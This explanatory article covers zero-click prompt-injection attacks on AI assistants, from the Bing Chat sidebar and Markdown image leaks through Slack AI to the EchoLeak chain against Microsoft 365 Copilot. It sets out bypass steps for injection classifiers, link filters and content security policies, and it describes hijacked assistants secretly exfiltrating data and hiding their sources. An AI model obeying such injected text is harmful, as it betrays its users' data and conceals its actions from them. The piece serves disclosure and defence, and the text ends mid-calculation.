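# Zero-click attacks on AI assistants that act with the viewing user's access

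## What a zero-click attack is, and whose access an assistant uses

A zero-click attack on an AI assistant steals a user's data, or acts in the user's name, without the user clicking a link or approving anything. The attacker writes instructions into something the assistant will read, such as a web page, an email or a proposed software change, and the assistant carries them out with the user's access. An assistant here is a product built on a language model that answers a user's requests and may also read data or act for that user.

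*30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the programmer Simon Willison's running log of such cases, describes a typical demonstration from November 2025 that targeted Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in assistant. The security firm PromptArmor prepared a web page that offered a guide to connecting software with an Oracle business system, and added extra instructions in type one pixel high. A programmer who opens the page sees the guide, while the assistant, which runs on Google's Gemini model, also reads the tiny type. In the demonstration, Gemini collected code samples and the access keys to a cloud account from the programmer's private files, then used a browser it controlled to send them to an outside site. Antigravity's default settings bar the assistant from the file that held the keys, but Gemini found another way to read it. Google had already listed this kind of data theft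 as a known issue that it was working to fix.

The stranger who wrote the page had no access to those files. The programmer did, and the assistant was working with the programmer's access.

### Why a model follows a stranger's text

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are fragments of words, and predicts the next one. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any web page the product fetches all go into that sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that there is no distinction between data and instructions inside the model, only a next token.

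Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Willison coined the term in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website's form runs as a command in the site's database. David C gives the example of a recruiter's screening tool. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve the application, and the tool follows it. Security people call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never uses the tool and only writes something it will later process. Attacks on assistants that work for somebody else are nearly always indirect. Many people also use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into misbehaving. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distinguishes the two, partly because developers who confuse them tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment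 for the model vendor that doesn't concern them.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text. A language model has no separate channel for data. Developers can put delimiters around a fetched page, label it as tool output or add a warning. These steps make attacks harder, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), they "do not create a hard security boundary".

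There is now some evidence on why the labels fail. Developers train models to recognise role tags, which mark text as the user's message, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool such as a web browser. The model should treat tool output as information and never as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state. They trained the probes on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag, then ran them on text whose tag and style disagreed. In one model, text written like a user's message but tagged as tool output registered as 88% user and 9% tool, which shows that the model was relying mostly on style.

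The same probes predicted whether attacks would work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak data and sorted them by how strongly the model mistook the injected text for a user's. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted, rose from 2% in the group where the model was least confused to 70% where it was most confused. This is a correlation, but a separate experiment on another kind of injected text comes closer to showing causation. When the researchers reworded the text to remove its imitated style but keep its argument, success fell from 61% to 10%.

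Even an assistant with better role perception could not tell from a sentence's wording alone whether it is an attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing a line that asks the reader to send the completed report to an address. That line is a legitimate command if the user has asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, but it is material to summarise if the user has asked for a summary. Similarly, an email that requests details of a share offering is either routine or hostile, depending on who sent it. A filter therefore needs the user's request and the system's record of where the text came from, as well as the suspicious text itself.

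The user cannot be expected to spot the line either. It may be in a comment, a note in the web page's source that a browser does not display. Chang and colleagues point out that an assistant that receives the source also receives the comment, while the person looking at the page sees nothing odd.

### Four triggers

These attacks differ in what the victim has to do. Some require no action. An attacker sends an email or files a bug report, and an assistant whose job is to sort the inbox or answer reports reads it without a user prompting it.

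Other attacks require the victim to open a page, which an assistant in the page or browser then reads without being asked. If opening the page is the only trigger, the attack is a page-view attack.

More often the victim also makes an ordinary request, such as "summarise this". Sasi Levi and the firm Noma Security reported an attack of this kind on Salesforce's AgentForce in September 2025, and Salesforce has since fixed the flaw. The attacker submitted instructions through a company's public enquiry form. When an employee asked the assistant about the enquiry, it drew up a reply that leaked the email addresses of the company's other prospects.

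Finally, the victim may have to click a link or button that the attacker supplied, which makes it a one-click attack. "Zero-click" here covers attacks in which the victim only receives content, opens a page, or makes an ordinary request to the assistant. It excludes any attack in which the victim has to approve an action.

An attack on an AI assistant is commonly called zero-click even if it works only after the user asks the assistant for something. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) applies the term to ReLeak, a set of three flaws that Microsoft has patched, although the victim had to ask Copilot to manage the inbox. Some people would reserve the term for attacks that need no action from the user, and they have a point, since a user who never asks the assistant about a poisoned email is safe from it. The looser usage seems more useful, because people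 use an assistant by asking it for things and cannot tell which request will be dangerous.

The same injected text can produce a zero-click attack or one that needs a click, depending on how the stolen data leaves. If the hijacked assistant prints a link with the data in its URL, the victim has to click it. If it displays an image with the data in its URL, the browser fetches the image automatically, and the attacker reads the data from the server's log. Willison (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot sent by email, needed no click because the researchers who found it got the image method to work.

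An attack that needs the user's approval is not zero-click, but in practice it may not succeed much less often. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding assistant and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

Security teams already have terms for this in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to rate a software flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Its User Interaction component records whether anybody besides the attacker must take part, and the score is highest when nobody has to. *User Interaction*, a page from CERT/CC, the vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, compares the older and newer definitions. Version 3.1 has two values. None means that the attack works without any user, and Required means that some user must first take some action. Required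 therefore doesn't distinguish a person who opens a web page from one who clicks through a security warning.

In November 2023, FIRST, the non-profit that owns the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, published version 4.0, which splits the Required value for user interaction into Passive and Active. Passive means the user has limited interaction with the vulnerable system and the attacker's material, which counts as involuntary and does not require the user to subvert any protection. Active means the user interacts specifically and consciously with both, or does something that defeats a protection, such as accepting a security warning.

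Opening a page falls under Passive. FIRST gives the example of using a website "modified to display malicious content when the page is rendered". Clicking a prepared link fits Active better, because FIRST lists reflected cross-site scripting there, and that attack usually reaches its victim through such a link. FIRST's examples include no AI assistants, so classifying an ordinary request to one takes some judgement. Passive looks right if the user is seen as using the product normally, but a scorer could argue for Active because the user deliberately pointed the assistant at the poisoned document.

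| What the victim does | Term | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the content arrives | zero-click | None | None |
| Opens a page | zero-click (page-view) | Required | Passive |
| Makes an ordinary request | zero-click | Required | Passive, arguably Active |
| Clicks the attacker's link | one-click | Required | Active |

### Sessions, and two older attacks that needed only a page view

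The harm any of these attacks does depends on what the assistant can reach, which on the web usually means the user's sessions. A web server treats each request as a new one, so when a user logs in, the site gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser attaches to later requests to that site. This logged-in state is called a session. For most purposes the site checks only the cookie, so it treats any request with a valid cookie as coming from the user.

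One browser may be logged in to a bank, a mailbox and an employer's internal site at the same time, so it has to keep their pages apart, which it does with the same-origin policy. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an origin as the scheme, host name and port of a web address. Two pages on the same host share an origin if both use plain http on the standard port. Changing one to https, dropping the "www" from its address or moving it to port 8080 gives it a different origin. A script can read data only if its page has the same origin as the data. The policy governs only what scripts do on their own, so a person can still copy text from one tab and paste it into another.

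In stored cross-site scripting, the attacker saves a script on a site that other people use, for instance in a comment, and the site fails to turn it into harmless text before showing it. According to *PCI v3.2-6.5.7*, a reference page from the security scanner vendor Invicti, the script runs as soon as someone visits the page and can hijack the visitor's session or act in the visitor's name. The same-origin policy doesn't stop the script, because it came from the site and so runs under the site's own origin.

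Cross-site request forgery starts from a page that the attacker controls. The same-origin policy stops that page from reading another site's data, but not from making the browser send that site a request. If the browser attaches the victim's cookie, a site such as a bank receives what looks like an order from its customer. The attacker cannot read the bank's reply, so the method is better suited to making changes than to stealing data. Sites defend themselves by placing a secret value in each genuine form, which the attacker's page cannot read and so cannot supply. Browsers can also withhold cookies from requests that a different site started.

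Injected text that reaches an assistant can go further than cross-site scripting, which gets the attacker into one origin, or request forgery, which lets the attacker write without reading. A browser agent, an assistant built into a browser or added as an extension, can read pages and usually click, type and navigate. It can read one site, keep what it read in its history, and write it into another site, as a person would with copy and paste but without any person deciding to. The browser's check doesn't apply because no script crosses a boundary between origins.

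Wang and colleagues show that this can happen without an attacker. A user asks for a summary of a page that has a second page, from a different origin, embedded in it. The agent summarises both and types the result into a text box on the outer page, so data from the embedded page moves to the outer one. An attacker who controls text on the receiving page can cause the same transfer deliberately, using injected text instead of a script. Wang and colleagues tested five browser agents and six underlying models, mostly on synthetic pages, and found violations throughout, both with and without an attacker.

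The defences against request forgery do not carry over either. They work because the attacker's page cannot read the genuine form, which contains a secret value. A hijacked browser agent opens that form in the user's session and fills it in, so the request comes from the site's own page with the correct secret value and cookie, and the site has very little left to check. This is the main reason an assistant that runs in the viewer's session is more exposed than a chatbot with no access to anything. Assistants outside the browser can be in a similar position. In CamoLeak, hidden instructions in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) ran with the permissions of whoever was viewing it.

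### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case of the underlying problem at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Users ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for its debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

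The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy traces the fault to a program that "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user who invoked it and the operators who licensed it, but has no way to specify which authority it is using for which file. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators added the licence. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single token that both names a file and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the debugging file and the operators would give it one for the statistics file, but nobody would give it one for the billing file.

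A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. An assistant in a logged-in session fits this description closely. In one respect it is more exposed than Hardy's compiler, because the compiler's user could misdirect one output to one file, while an attacker who gets text in front of an assistant can try to give it an entirely new task. David C argues that designers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so they should assume that some attacks will succeed. In his view, the worst case for a product is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools the model can call.

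### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison's "lethal trifecta", from his June 2025 post, is a test only for vulnerability to data theft. An assistant is vulnerable if it can access private data, read content that an attacker might have written, and communicate with the outside. In the Antigravity demonstration, the three elements were the programmer's files, the web page with the tiny type, and the browser. Each is an ordinary feature that users want, and the danger comes from combining them. A tool that reads email supplies both private data and untrusted content by itself, since anyone can send an email.

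Willison's list of affected products ran from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's early browser agent, in February 2025, and included assistants from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack, Anthropic and xAI. Vendors fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. Attackers could still hijack the model, but it could no longer send them data.

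It is hard to block every route by which a hijacked assistant can send data to an attacker. Many sites use a content security policy, which lists the sources from which their pages may load images, scripts and other content, so that the assistant cannot display an image from the attacker's server. Salesforce had such a policy when Noma Security tested AgentForce, but it still listed a domain whose registration had lapsed. The researchers bought the domain and received the data there. Blocking every route is harder when users connect their own tools to an assistant, because no single vendor then sees the whole combination.

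People now disagree about how much to rely on blocking the ways data can leave and how much on the model's own resistance to attack. Willison argues that the only reliable defense is to remove one of the three ingredients, because a determined attacker can use the 1% of attacks that a 99% effective filter misses. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes this approach. It limits outgoing network requests but does not try to keep injected text away from the model. Anthropic has put more weight on resistance. In a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its then-current models in its coding assistant's auto mode, where automated checks replace most user approvals. Willison would like independent confirmation. He doubts that any such mode could catch a software project whose test instructions tell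 the assistant to run a malicious package, because the user asked it to run the project's tests.

The trifecta doesn't cover attacks that aim to make the assistant take an action. A hijacked browser agent that transfers money or deletes a mailbox doesn't need to send data out, because the damage happens inside the session. The confused deputy covers these cases too, and David C relays a rule for them from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the user's accounts, because the stranger has none.

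## 2023–2024: Assistants begin to read the page the user has open

The first chatbots that read web pages for their users had little access for an attacker to misuse. In early 2023 Microsoft offered Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, in a sidebar of its Edge browser. If the user turned on an optional feature, the chatbot could read the open page and answer questions about it.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts text in material that an assistant reads. Before then, people had mostly treated prompt injection as something a user typed into a chatbot. The attacker's text could be on a web page that ranks well in searches, in an email that an assistant sorts, or in a code library that a programming assistant reads. The attacker needs little technical skill and no control over the model.

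### The Bing Chat sidebar

To test this on Bing Chat, the researchers hid instructions in the comments of a web page's source code. They opened the page as a file on their own computer so that no real user would come across it.

In one session a researcher played the user and asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked whether the user had plans and what he did for work. The user said he was a journalist and later gave a name. Bing Chat then urged him to follow a link that ended in a scrambled version of the name. The hidden text had set only the goal of getting the user's real name without raising suspicion, and the model itself came up with the small talk and the arguments for following the link.

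The attack worked only if the user had switched on the page-reading feature, had the attacker's page open, and started a conversation in the sidebar. The user did not have to ask about the page. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) described one variant, in which the chatbot posed as a Microsoft employee selling discounted products, as requiring only a visit to the page. Greshake was more exact in Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*, explaining that Bing inserted some content from the current tab when the sidebar conversation began. The attack was therefore zero-click, but viewing the page was not enough to trigger it, because the victim also had to make an ordinary request.

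The hidden text continued to affect the assistant until the user cleared the conversation and closed the page. Greshake added that an attacker would not need to own the site, since a comment on someone else's page would be enough.

Greshake and colleagues reported no success rate, which they thought would be hard to measure in an open-ended conversation, but they said their instructions often worked on the first attempt. Because they tested on local files, their results did not show whether the method would work on the public web. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told MIT Technology Review that it did. He had added white text to his online biography asking Bing to mention a cow. GPT-4 later wrote that he had won several awards, "but unfortunately none for his work with cows".

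Microsoft told Vice that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge and that the company was taking action to protect customers. In the 2024 slides *Piloting Edge Copilot*, Kokatsu reported a further weakness in the sidebar's successor. Any website could embed the service behind it and send it commands, so a page could apparently enter text in the chat on the user's behalf.

### How an image carries data out

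The journalist in the Bing Chat test could have refused to give his name or click the link. In the spring of 2023, software engineer Roman Samoilenko and security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, independently found a way to take data without either step.

1. The attacker's instructions reach the model, for instance in a page that the user has asked about.
2. The model follows them and writes an image reference in Markdown, a simple notation that chat products use for formatting. The image's address is on the attacker's server, and the model adds private text to the end of it.
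3. The chat window turns the reference into an image on the page, and the browser requests that image at once, without asking the user.
4. The attacker's server records the address that the browser requested, which includes the private text.

The server can return a transparent one-pixel image, so the user sees nothing. The same-origin policy does not help, because the attacker needs only the request.

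The attack in Samoilenko's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* still required the victim to paste the instructions into ChatGPT. When a user copied text from the attacker's website, a script on the site added hidden instructions to the copied text, and the user then pasted both into ChatGPT. The instructions could also apply to later answers, so that each further question leaked as the user asked it. Samoilenko acknowledged that the attack sometimes failed because ChatGPT's answers varied from one attempt to the next, and that it extracted the user's questions and code much more easily than passwords.

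Rehberger's attack on Bing Chat did not require the user to paste anything. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes a test page that contained hidden instructions and, further down, a secret. After the user opened the page and chatted for two turns, the chatbot produced an image whose address contained the secret and a summary of the page and the chat. Rehberger concluded that a comment or an advertisement could steal any other data on the same page. That would matter most on a page that shows a logged-in user things the commenter cannot see.

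He found the same leak in other products, and the vendors responded differently.

| Product | Reported | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 8 April 2023 | Fixed by 15 June 2023; a content security policy let images load only from a few Microsoft addresses |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 9 April 2023 | Declined at first; from December 2023 the web version checked an image's address before loading it |
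| Claude (Anthropic) | 12 July 2023 | Closed on 26 July 2023; the user had to click to show an image |
| Bard (Google) | 19 September 2023 | Confirmed as fixed on 19 October 2023; probably a filter on what the model could put in an address |

OpenAI told Rehberger that loading images was a feature and that it planned no changes, according to his post *ChatGPT Plugins*. This was a poor decision, since the three other vendors each closed the leak within about two months of his report. OpenAI later added a check that gave only partial protection. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that the iPhone app still lacked the check and that small amounts of text could still get past it on the web.

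Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* describes Anthropic's fix, which still allowed data to leak, but only if the user clicked. Rehberger thought this was imperfect but enough to stop automatic theft.

Google's Bard already had a content security policy, but it allowed images from any Google address, and Google lets the public run small programs on one of its own addresses. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how Rehberger used such a program to collect the data. Two years later, Noma Security exploited the same kind of weakness in Salesforce's policy, which included an expired domain.

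These changes did not permanently fix the problem. In May 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported that Permiso Security had found ChatGPT automatically fetching images named in web pages it had just summarised.

### Why the harm stayed small

Bing Chat in the sidebar could read the open page and the conversation, and search the web. It could not open the user's mailbox or files, or click and type on another site. An attacker who took it over could steal what was on the page or in the chat, or try to persuade the user to do something. At the time, the risk seemed limited to one conversation. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, Rehberger described earlier demonstrations, such as making Bing Chat talk like a pirate, as "mostly amusing and harmless".

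Leaks seemed more serious when outside text could reach the model. Rehberger found the image leak in a Google tool for developers in August 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*, he rated it only medium severity because the tool had no features yet that could pull in outside content, so a user would have had to paste the hostile text. Google judged the problem to have high impact and low likelihood.

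Greshake and colleagues had to build their own assistants to demonstrate more serious attacks. These mock-ups could read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes between sessions, but their tools returned prepared content and touched no real accounts. In one test, an instruction in an email made the assistant forward that email to the user's contacts, as a computer worm would. In another, the assistant saved the hostile instructions in its notes. It behaved normally after a reset, but came back under the attacker's control when the user asked it to read the notes. The researchers had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and mail, so they could not check whether a real product would do the same.

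In the spring of 2023, OpenAI let ChatGPT use plugins, add-ons that connected it to other services. Rehberger wrote a web page containing instructions for ChatGPT and opened it with a browsing plugin. ChatGPT followed the instructions and fetched the user's latest email through a second plugin from Zapier, a company that links web services together. It then summarised the email and sent the summary to Rehberger's server as part of a web address. The victim only had to ask ChatGPT to read the page.

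The attack worked only on people who had installed both plugins and given Zapier access to their mailbox, so few were exposed. Zapier then required users to confirm such actions outside the chat, while logged in. Rehberger noted that confirmation inside the chat would have been useless because an attacker could instruct ChatGPT to supply it.

### The hope for better instructions and filters

Many people in the industry expected to fix the underlying problem by marking instructions more clearly. In March 2023 OpenAI published a format that labelled each piece of text with its source. According to Vice, its developers wrote that this gave them an opportunity to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". OpenAI's training material for developers also recommended putting markers around untrusted text. In *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, Willison (2023) called such markers ineffective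 and their use a sign that people understood the problem poorly.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new 'instruction hierarchy' could make AI models harder to fool* describes a method that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024. Models had often given a developer's instructions the same priority as text from users and third parties, and the method aimed to rank them. That July, OpenAI released a small model, GPT-4o mini, with this training. Asked whether it should stop attacks that tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions, Olivier Godement, who led OpenAI's platform for developers, said "That's exactly it", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Latest Model Closes the 'Ignore All Previous Instructions' Loophole*. Rehberger tested the model over a weekend and concluded in Embrace The Red's *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* that system instructions were "still not a security boundary".

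Others had been less hopeful. Greshake wrote in *The Dark Side of LLMs* in March 2023 that language models would be unsafe until people could mitigate injections, and that nobody knew how. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's AI security work, told MIT Technology Review that there was "no silver bullet at this point".

Greshake and colleagues questioned filters that remove instructions from fetched text, because a filter must be capable enough to recognize those instructions. If the filter is itself a model that follows instructions, an attacker can target it too. A simpler model may miss disguised instructions. They had already disguised some with Base64, a standard encoding that makes text look like random characters, and Bing Chat decoded and followed them. A supervising model that never sees the fetched text would avoid being targeted this way, but it could not detect a false summary.

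The doubters were right about the period that followed. In 2025, Schneier published *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* called the problem a "frontier security challenge". Ye and colleagues' probes later suggested why source labels had not been enough.

### Slack AI, and a link the victim had to click

By the summer of 2024, some assistants could search a company's private messages. Slack AI, a feature of the workplace chat service Slack, answered questions using any message the user could see, including those in the user's private channels and in every public channel in the workspace, even those the user had never joined.

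PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how an attacker could take a secret from a private channel. In its example, the victim had saved an API key, a password that one program uses to log in to another, in a private channel. The attacker, who had an account in the same workspace, created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, its search retrieved both messages. The model followed the attacker's instruction and replied with a false error message and a link for logging in again. The link led to the attacker's site, and its address contained the key.

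Nothing left Slack until the victim clicked that link, so this was a one-click attack. The attacker had never seen the key and did not need to, because the model filled it in as instructed. The victim had little reason to be suspicious, because the answer cited only the victim's own private channel and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August 2024. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that any member could search public channels by design. As Willison remarked at the time, this missed the point, because the complaint was about the leak of a private key, not access to public messages. PromptArmor published its account on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day. Slack (2024) called the circumstances "very limited and specific" and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access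 to customer data. SC Media likewise described the risk as phishing by an insider.

That description fitted the attack PromptArmor had tested, but an attacker did not always need a click. Chat services such as Slack and Discord often fetch a link as soon as someone posts it, to show a preview. The next day, Willison relayed a warning from Rehberger that a hijacked chatbot could use these previews to leak data by posting a link that nobody clicks. Developers can turn off previews for messages that their programs post.

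### Mail, files and repositories

On the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files and connected Google Drive folders, which weakened the requirement that an attacker be an insider. Someone with no Slack account could put instructions in white text in a PDF, which an employee might then download and upload to Slack. PromptArmor thought this attack was highly likely to work but had not tested it, because it had finished its tests before the change.

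Other assistants had already gained similar access. Google connected Bard to users' Gmail, Docs and Drive in September 2023, and Rehberger's attack started through that connection. He pointed out that an attacker could share a hostile document with someone who hadn't requested it and wait for that person to ask Bard about it. GitHub's Copilot Chat could read a programmer's private code in the editor. It could also leak data through images until GitHub blocked images from untrusted domains in June 2024, as Willison noted.

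ChatGPT began to keep information from earlier conversations and supply it to the model in new ones. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* reports that a hostile page could then expose past chats as well as the current one. In 2025 the EchoLeak attack used image loading against Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could search an employee's mail and files.

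## January–December 2025: EchoLeak, an email that leaks files without a click

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the employer's mail, files and chat messages. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, found that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending the employee a single email, which the employee did not have to open. The researchers called the attack EchoLeak, and the flaw is publicly listed as CVE-2025-32711. Aim Labs describes the attack in Itay Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (2025), and Willison's post of the same title comments on it.

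### A stranger's email among internal files

Only an organisation's employees can use its Copilot, so the attacker, who had no account there, could not ask it anything. The attack required only an employee's email address, and the email could come from any sender.

When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's input next to the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Because Copilot selects material by relevance, and a mailbox holds messages from outsiders as well as colleagues, a stranger's email could end up in the same input as an internal contract. The model reads that input as one sequence.

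The email still had to match the user's question for Copilot to retrieve it. Search systems of this kind often turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetch the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Microsoft has not published how Copilot's search works, so Aim's researchers had to guess. An email on one subject would come up only when somebody asked about that subject, so the researchers wrote a long email with sections on routine office matters, such as leave and staff induction, and repeated the instructions in each. In their tests, Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. They gave no rate, so it is unclear how often an ordinary question would have set off the attack.

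Once in the model's input, the instructions prompted it for the most sensitive item there. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes a language model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged program to fetch things for it, as in Hardy's confused deputy.

The attacker could take only what was in Copilot's input: the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had retrieved for the question, and details it loads in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The employee's question largely determined what could be stolen, but this was a weak limit because people tend to ask Copilot about what they are working on. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, describes the email as able to make Copilot access internal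 files, which suggests a wider reach than Aim's account supports.

### From one click to none

Microsoft had anticipated attacks by email and had several controls against them. Aim's researchers bypassed these one at a time, and for part of that process their attack still required a click.

The email first had to pass a classifier, a model trained to spot injected instructions before they reach Copilot. The researchers worded the instructions as though they were meant for the employee and never mentioned an assistant or AI, and the classifier let the email through. Ravia blames a shortage of good training data, since injected text can take almost any subject, tone or language. Chang and colleagues' point about context suggests that more data would only partly help, because a request that looks like normal business to a human reader may be legitimate.

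The attacker now controlled the model but had no way to get data out. The researchers first tried a link to their own server with the stolen text in its address. Copilot removes links to outside sites from its answers before the user sees them, but its filter caught only the usual Markdown form, in which the address sits right beside the link's text. Markdown also allows the address to stand separately, connected to the text by a label. A link written this way stayed in the answer and would send the data out if the employee clicked it. This was a one-click attack, like the one on Slack AI the year before and some later ones on Copilot.

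To remove the need for a click, the researchers used the image leak that Samoilenko and Rehberger had found in 2023. Markdown images have the same alternative form as links, and the filter missed that too, so Copilot's answer contained an image whose address carried the secret. But the content security policy allowed images from only about 30 addresses, nearly all of them Microsoft's, so the browser blocked the request to the attacker's server.

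The last step was to find a service at an allowed address that would contact the attacker's server. SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, had a feature that fetched content from other sites, and the researchers got data out through it. However, the employee first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site, so this route was not zero-click. The researchers then found a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address it received, without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams forwarded the request, with the secret in it, to the attacker.

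| Stage reached | Control passed | What the employee still had to do after asking Copilot a question |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions reach the model | Injection classifier | No way out for the data yet |
| Link appears in the answer | Removal of outside links | Click the link |
| Image appears in the answer | Removal of outside images | Click the link, since the browser blocks the image |
| Teams fetches the attacker's address | Content security policy | Nothing |

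The weakness in the last row is the same one Rehberger found in Bard's policy in 2023. A list of allowed addresses can't stop a leak if an attacker can use any service on it to receive the data.

Copilot normally cites the emails it uses, which might have exposed the attack. The researchers therefore added a line asking the reader, for compliance reasons, never to refer to this email, and Copilot followed the instruction. Reddy and Gujral write that the employee would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken image.

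Reddy and Gujral also analysed which defences would have stopped the chain, working from published descriptions without testing any of the defences. They concluded that marking outside text as untrusted would make the model less likely to obey instructions in it but would leave open the route for sending data out. A strict content security policy would close that route whatever the model did. They also suggest keeping external mail out of answers about internal matters unless the user asks for it. That would have stopped EchoLeak completely but made the assistant less useful, since much of what people want from a mail assistant concerns messages from outside.

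### Disclosure and the fix

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began fixing it in April and completed the fix in May, according to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, and published its advisory on 11 June. Aim made the details public the same day. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the firm had waited until Microsoft had dealt with the flaw. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

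Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a question-and-answer page for customers, says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded exploitation as "none" three days after publication. Employees would have had little chance of noticing an attack, so the finding depends mainly on Microsoft's statement. Microsoft was well placed to check, though, because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service.

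This makes some of the language about EchoLeak misleading. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, and they write that earlier attacks had been considered largely theoretical because nobody had confirmed a breach. Nobody confirmed a breach with EchoLeak either. It was "real-world" only in that its target was a widely used product with its normal defences switched on.

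Aim's two accounts also differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. According to the question-and-answer page, organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches introduced such options, which may explain the difference. Either way, organisations that had left Copilot on its default settings were exposed.

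Aim described EchoLeak as the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application, but Willison called it an extended variant of a leak already seen in "a dozen different products". Two years earlier, Rehberger had taken data out of Bing Chat through an image, also without a click. Aim replied that earlier attacks either worked only when the user directed the chatbot to a malicious source or tightly limited what the attacker could take. In Rehberger's test the user had opened the hostile page, whereas in EchoLeak Copilot's search brought in the attacker's email without the employee choosing it. That difference seems a fair basis for calling EchoLeak new, and it matters more than whether the attack was first, because people can't avoid a document they don't know their assistant is reading.

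### What the missing click is worth in the severity score

Aim's researchers needed two further steps to turn the one-click attack into a zero-click one. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems rates a prompt injection that steals another user's data as Critical if it requires no user interaction, and as Important, one level lower, if it takes one or more clicks.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives Microsoft's CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10 and the assessments behind it. An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network without special conditions, an account or any action by a user. The harm reaches beyond the part of the system that has the flaw. Microsoft rated the loss of confidentiality high and the loss of integrity low, with no loss of availability.

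FIRST's specification for version 3.1 gives each choice a number and combines the numbers into two parts. One part covers impact, starting with the three kinds of loss:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

Because the scope changed, the formula then gives:

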